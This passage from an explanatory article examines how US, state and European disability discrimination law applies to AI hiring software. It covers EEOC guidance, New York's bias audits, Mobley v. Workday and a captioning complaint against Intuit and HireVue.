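The memory game might be valid for most people but still wrong about the blind applicant, whose memory could be excellent. Even a correct prediction can mislead if it doesn't account for accommodations. A personality test may accurately predict that someone with post-traumatic stress disorder would struggle to ignore distractions in an ordinary office. But the employer may have to give that person a quiet desk or let them wear noise-cancelling headphones, and the test doesn't predict how they would work under those conditions.

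Alongside the ban on screening out, employers must provide reasonable accommodation, which means changing the way things are done so that a disabled person can apply for or do a job. An applicant can request this without mentioning the law, by telling the employer, or the company running the test for it, that a medical condition may make the test difficult. The employer may ask for medical evidence if the disability isn't obvious. It must then offer another format or a more accurate assessment unless that would cause significant difficulty or expense, but it never has to lower its standards for the work.

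Under this duty, each of the three applicants to the hypothetical employer could ask for a different change, and none would have to show how other disabled applicants fared.

### Why group averages work differently for race and sex

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Someone who alleges unintentional discrimination must identify a practice and show that it disproportionately harms a group, for which they can use selection rates and the four-fifths rule. The employer must then justify the practice as necessary for the job. Even if the employer does so, the claimant can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

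Good overall results don't always protect an employer under Title VII. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees failed a written promotion test at a higher rate than white employees, but the state then promoted enough Black candidates to offset the difference. The Supreme Court held that the final totals were not a defense to the employees' claim. The employees still needed the test's pass rates by race to make their case.

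According to the EEOC, an employer may violate disability law by using software that a vendor calls "bias-free." Vendors usually mean that they have compared average results for groups such as men and women and adjusted the software to shrink the differences. Even if a vendor did the same for disabled people, the software could still screen out an individual. "Each disability is unique," the EEOC wrote, and a person may do badly because of a disability even if other disabled people do well.

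The reasoning is a sound objection to clearing software on the basis of a pooled rate. In the earlier example, the software selected 155 of 200 qualified disabled applicants but only 5 of the 20 with a speech impairment, and the pooled rate would not rebut a claim by one of the 15 rejected applicants with a speech impairment. Counting is still useful, because the law also forbids screening out a *class* of disabled people, and 5 out of 20 would be good evidence of that. The EEOC itself suggested asking vendors whether the traits they measure are correlated with certain disabilities.

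The law also limits the disability data available to an auditor. Before making a job offer, an American employer generally may not ask whether an applicant is disabled, or ask questions likely to reveal it. The "disabled" box on the invented application form would therefore be legally risky. The main exception is voluntary self-identification for affirmative action, for which federal contractors have used a separate form. The EEOC noted that vendors who test software on current employees will generally have no way to know which of them are disabled.

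A developer who had disability labels would have more freedom to use them than race labels. Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from using different pass marks for different races or sexes. The ADA has no such ban, and the 2008 act prevents people from suing for discrimination on the grounds that they are not disabled. Wang similarly notes that, under constitutional law, American courts apply a stricter test to the use of race than to the use of gender. A separate pass mark for disabled applicants would probably be lawful, but, as the earlier examples showed, it might not help the woman who stutters.

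### What became of the federal guidance

The EEOC removed its 2022 document in January 2025. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) links the removal to a White House order on AI policy and to Andrea Lucas's appointment as the EEOC's acting chair. The agency also took down a 2023 document about AI and Title VII. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the EEOC had relied on such guidance in 2024, when it supported an applicant suing the software company Workday.

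The pages were still missing over a year later. The National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that a page called "Artificial Intelligence and the ADA" was still online in March 2026, but its links to the detailed guidance no longer worked.

The removal didn't change the law. The document stated that it had no legal force and applied existing principles, and Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told TechTarget that AI guidance of this kind doesn't change the law. But employers lost a plain explanation that a good average result for disabled people doesn't show that a tool complies with disability law. A vendor that knows only Title VII could easily assume that it does.

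Enforcement has probably suffered more. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists, who are critical to proving unintentional discrimination by software. In September 2025 it also told its field offices to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. A claim over a refused request for captions doesn't need a statistician, so individual claims under disability law should survive these changes better than claims based on group figures.

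### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, was the first in the United States to require bias audits of hiring software. An independent auditor must examine the software each year, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor calculates each category's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most-selected category. For software that produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median.

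The audit categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. They come from the staff reports that larger employers file with the federal government, which don't cover disability, so the audit doesn't either. Auditors may drop categories that make up less than 2% of the data, but that rule applies only to categories the law covers. An audit of the invented interview software would include a ratio for Asian women but none for people who stutter or for disabled people as a whole.

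Adding a single disability ratio would not help much, since the software in the example passes the four-fifths test by a wide margin. Under the EEOC's reasoning, a disability audit would instead check things such as whether deaf applicants get captions and whether the transcription works for people with speech impairments. New York's law takes a small step in this direction by requiring employers to notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software and explain how to request another process or an accommodation. But under the city's rules, the law itself doesn't require an employer to offer another process.

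According to the National Law Review, a state comptroller's review published in December 2025 found that the city had received only two complaints about the audits in two years. The comptroller's staff looked at 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible violations that the city had missed.

### California, Colorado and other states

California's regulations on automated hiring decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. They cover both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, treat software vendors as the employer's agents, and require employers to keep records for four years. Testing for bias counts as evidence in a discrimination claim. Under the regulations, software that measures reaction time or dexterity may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, and an employer may have to accommodate them. An employer in California therefore needs both to compare outcomes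 between groups and to accommodate individuals.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering lending, housing and health care as well as jobs. It would require companies to assess the impact of their systems, notify the people affected and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination covers harm to individuals as well as groups, and explicitly includes disability. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect, and as of March 2026 it was due to start on 30 June 2026.

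Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, while a Texas law that took effect the same day requires proof of intent to discriminate. If nobody meant the interview software to misjudge people who stutter, the Texas law would not help the applicant. She could still rely on the ADA, which applies in every state to employers with at least 15 workers.

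### Comparing people with the same disability in Europe

European law recognizes a group between the individual and disabled people as a whole, made up of people with the same disability. The European Union's 2000 directive on equality at work defines indirect discrimination as a neutral rule that puts people with "a particular disability" at a disadvantage. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, people share the characteristic of disability only if they have the same disability. Under either law, the natural comparison for the woman who stutters is between people who stutter and other people, so a good average for disabled applicants would be irrelevant.

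In a British case, Terri Brookes, who has Asperger's syndrome, applied to train as a government lawyer and asked to write short answers to a multiple-choice test of judgement. The recruiters refused, and she narrowly failed. In 2017 an appeal tribunal upheld her claims of indirect discrimination and failure to make a reasonable adjustment. She needed evidence that the format disadvantaged people with Asperger's, but she didn't need a pass rate for all disabled applicants.

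The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes hiring software as high-risk and adds duties for the companies that make and use it. Developers must meet accessibility requirements and check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act doesn't prescribe ratios or a list of groups, so a developer has to decide how finely to divide disability into groups.

Information about a disability is health data, which EU privacy law normally bars others from using. As passed in 2024, the AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if this was strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not do. Developers had to protect people's identities, delete the data afterward, and keep other parties from seeing it. That last condition would make it hard to pool records from many employers, which could provide large enough samples to measure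 small groups such as people who stutter.

Most of these duties have not started yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

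### Mobley v. Workday

The largest American case over hiring software includes disability claims. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he says that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and that all of them rejected him, some within hours. Workday denies discriminating and says that its customers make the decisions. The court dismissed the first version of the suit in January 2024. That July, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's amended claims of disparate impact based on race, age and disability proceed, but rejected the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose.

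The age claim has gone furthest. In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants over 40 to pursue it collectively. Workday objected that results could differ between employers, but she reasoned that statistics could prove the net effect of a unified policy, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, has framed her disability claim differently. Lin dismissed an earlier version in 2026 but let her revise it. The new version alleges that hiring software can pick up "proxy indicators" of illness, such as medical leave or a pattern of work that suggests treatment and recovery, and reject people because of them. On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss it on the procedural ground that the new allegations fell within the changes she had permitted, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California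 Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) presents the decision simply as a ruling that Workday must face the proxy claim. Lin has not decided whether the software works as Hughes alleges.

Hughes's theory works well for a group whose members have different disabilities. A gap in someone's work history might follow chemotherapy, a depressive episode or spinal surgery. People with these conditions have little in common medically, but software that penalises gaps would treat them alike, so they form a group because they face the same barrier. The theory would not help a deaf applicant with an unbroken work history.

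In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes, including one for disability. Workday replied on 10 November that the classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. It also argued that the three features at issue came from two companies that trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filing and notes that these are arguments, not findings. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. The June order remains her latest ruling on disability, although in July she refused to let Workday appeal early over the age claims.

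If differences between employers could break up a class, differences between impairments are likely to be a further obstacle for the disability plaintiffs. Courts may also expect statistical evidence when a claim concerns a group. In *SSA sheds 7,000 jobs as court rejects disability access challenge*, Santiago (2026) reports that a court rejected a disability-access challenge involving the Social Security Administration in October 2026 and noted the lack of statistical evidence of disparate impact.

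### Complaints over automated interviews

A complaint from March 2025 closely resembles the invented example. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed it with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency for a Deaf Indigenous woman who had applied for a promotion at the software company Intuit. Her application included a video interview on HireVue's platform. According to the complaint, she asked for captions typed by a person because automatic ones would be unreliable, and Intuit refused. It then rejected her, and her feedback included advice to practise "active listening". Both companies denied wrongdoing, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used HireVue's AI scoring in the interview.

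Her accommodation claim doesn't depend on the dispute over scoring. If she needed human captioning to follow the questions and Intuit could reasonably have provided it, the refusal would be unlawful even if a person had scored every answer. She also knew about the barrier before the interview and could ask for a specific remedy.

### What the individual approach asks of applicants

Many applicants don't have that advantage. In the invented interview, the deaf applicant sees at once that there are no captions, and the man with diabetes soon finds out that he can't pause the test. The woman who stutters hears the questions and answers them well, but she may never learn that the software garbled her answers in the transcript, so she has no obvious reason to bring the claim that disability law gives her.

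A rejection is also weak evidence, because most applications are rejected. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. Experts told Reuters that there had been few lawsuits over hiring software partly because many applicants don't know when employers use it. Those who sue may struggle to show that software scored them. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its software scored the overwhelming majority of the people in the age case.

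Applicants who do suspect a problem have to disclose a condition, and perhaps document it, to an employer who has not yet decided whether to hire them. The law requires the employer to keep medical information confidential and separate from personnel files. But the hiring experiments described earlier give applicants reason to worry, and someone who fears being marked down for depression may prefer to take the test as it is. Applicants also usually have only 180 days to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 where a state or local law also applies.

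Accommodation also tends to fix the problem for one person at a time. If the employer lets the woman who stutters type her answers, the next applicant who stutters may face the same software and have to notice the problem, disclose the stutter and ask again. Group statistics can reveal a fault that no applicant could see, and nobody has to complain first. But individual accommodation better protects people whose group is too small to measure.

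The gap would narrow if employers followed the EEOC's advice to tell applicants in advance which traits the software measures, how it measures them, and which disabilities might lower the score. An employer could go further and show each applicant the transcript that the software scored, along with a way to ask for another format. The woman who stutters could then see the garbled words while there was still time to type her answers.
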